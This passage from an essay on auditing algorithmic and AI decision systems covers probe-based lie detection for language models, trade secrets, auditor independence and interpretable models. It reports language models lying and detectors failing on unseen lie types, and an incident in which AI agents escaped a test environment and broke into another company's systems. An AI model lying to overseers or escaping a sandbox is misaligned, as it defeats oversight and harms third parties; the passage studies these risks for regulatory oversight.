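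These probes had to detect whether the internal values supplied by the provider were genuine. A bank inspector with a working copy of the model should be able to do better, because she can run the query herself and compare the answers. She still has to establish that her copy is the model the bank uses. The audited models in both tasks were also tiny, with only five input features, so the figures are a poor guide to real systems.

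The third task was to detect lies by language models with up to 72 billion parameters. With 3,000 transcripts, the probes scored 0.90 without access to the hidden layers and 0.98 with access to one. With one layer and only 100 transcripts, they scored 0.92. Probes with the most data and full access averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but scored only 0.67 on other kinds. A regulator who bought a lie detector for a chatbot's explanations would therefore need to test it on kinds of lies that its makers had never seen.

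Goyal and colleagues conclude that regulators should decide on access, data and computing power together, based on the audit's purpose. A regulator checking whether a bank approves foreigners less often may need little more than a large number of decisions, but one who suspects the bank of faking its answers needs access to its internal systems.

### Secrecy, cost and captured auditors

Companies object that inspections could expose their trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard: software that lets auditors test a model without copying it, secure rooms, and legal duties of confidentiality like those in other industries with audits. In 2021, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated. Google may often be right about performance,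 but a bank's model can predict repayment very well while the bank's letters give false reasons, and no measure of performance would reveal that.

Security is a more serious concern for valuable models, since anyone who stole the weights could run the model themselves. But Goyal and colleagues note that people can already copy some of a model's abilities or extract its training data through ordinary API access, so refusing inspections doesn't remove the risk. Cryptographic proofs can keep the weights secret from the checker too, but they don't cover the documents and data that an inspector would want to read.

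Inspections also cost money, and whoever pays may gain influence over the auditor. Under the Digital Services Act, the platform chooses and pays its own auditor, though the Act has rules on independence. Companies can also limit an auditor by narrowing the task. After OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could address only seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report.

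A public inspector is less dependent on the company, but may have too few staff to visit often. Random inspections would help. If an authority checked 2% of lenders each year, a lender that lied continuously would have about an 18% chance of being inspected within ten years, so the penalty would have to be large to deter it.

### Requiring models that people can read

Regulators could avoid some of this work by requiring simple models for important decisions. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the original model, because a completely faithful one would make the original unnecessary. An interpretable model, such as a short list of rules or a scorecard, is its own explanation.

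The main objection is that simple models may be less accurate. Rudin replied that there is often no such trade-off when the data consist of meaningful features, such as income and past defaults. One of her examples was a list of three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* reports that its lending model was as accurate as other neural networks on the data used.

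These examples show that a readable model can be almost as accurate as a complex one, but not that it always is. A lender with millions of customers and thousands of features might get better accuracy from a more complex model, and even one percentage point would mean 10,000 more correct decisions per million. Nobody has a readable scorecard that can do what a chatbot does, and the loss of accuracy would probably be much larger for images and text.

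Rudin also suggested a milder rule requiring organisations that introduce a black-box model to report how accurate an interpretable one would be. This would replace the general dispute with a measurement for each use. But the measurement needs plenty of data. In a test on 200 customers, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so a regulator couldn't tell whether a two-point advantage was real. With a million customers, the standard error would be about 0.04 points.

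An inspector could read an interpretable model and see whether it used citizenship, which would make her job much easier. But an interpretable model would not protect an applicant who never sees it. Le Merrer and Trédan's method of pruning a decision tree works because the provider has a simple, readable model to edit.

The law could require the bank to publish its model. This would let applicants work out their own results, but it might also help some of them game the model. Even publication would not always expose a lie. Suppose the bank announced a threshold of £45,000 for everybody but kept lending to citizens who earned £25,000. Every refused applicant would find that her refusal followed the published rule. The only decisions that broke the rule would be loans to citizens who earned too little, and those citizens would have little reason to complain.
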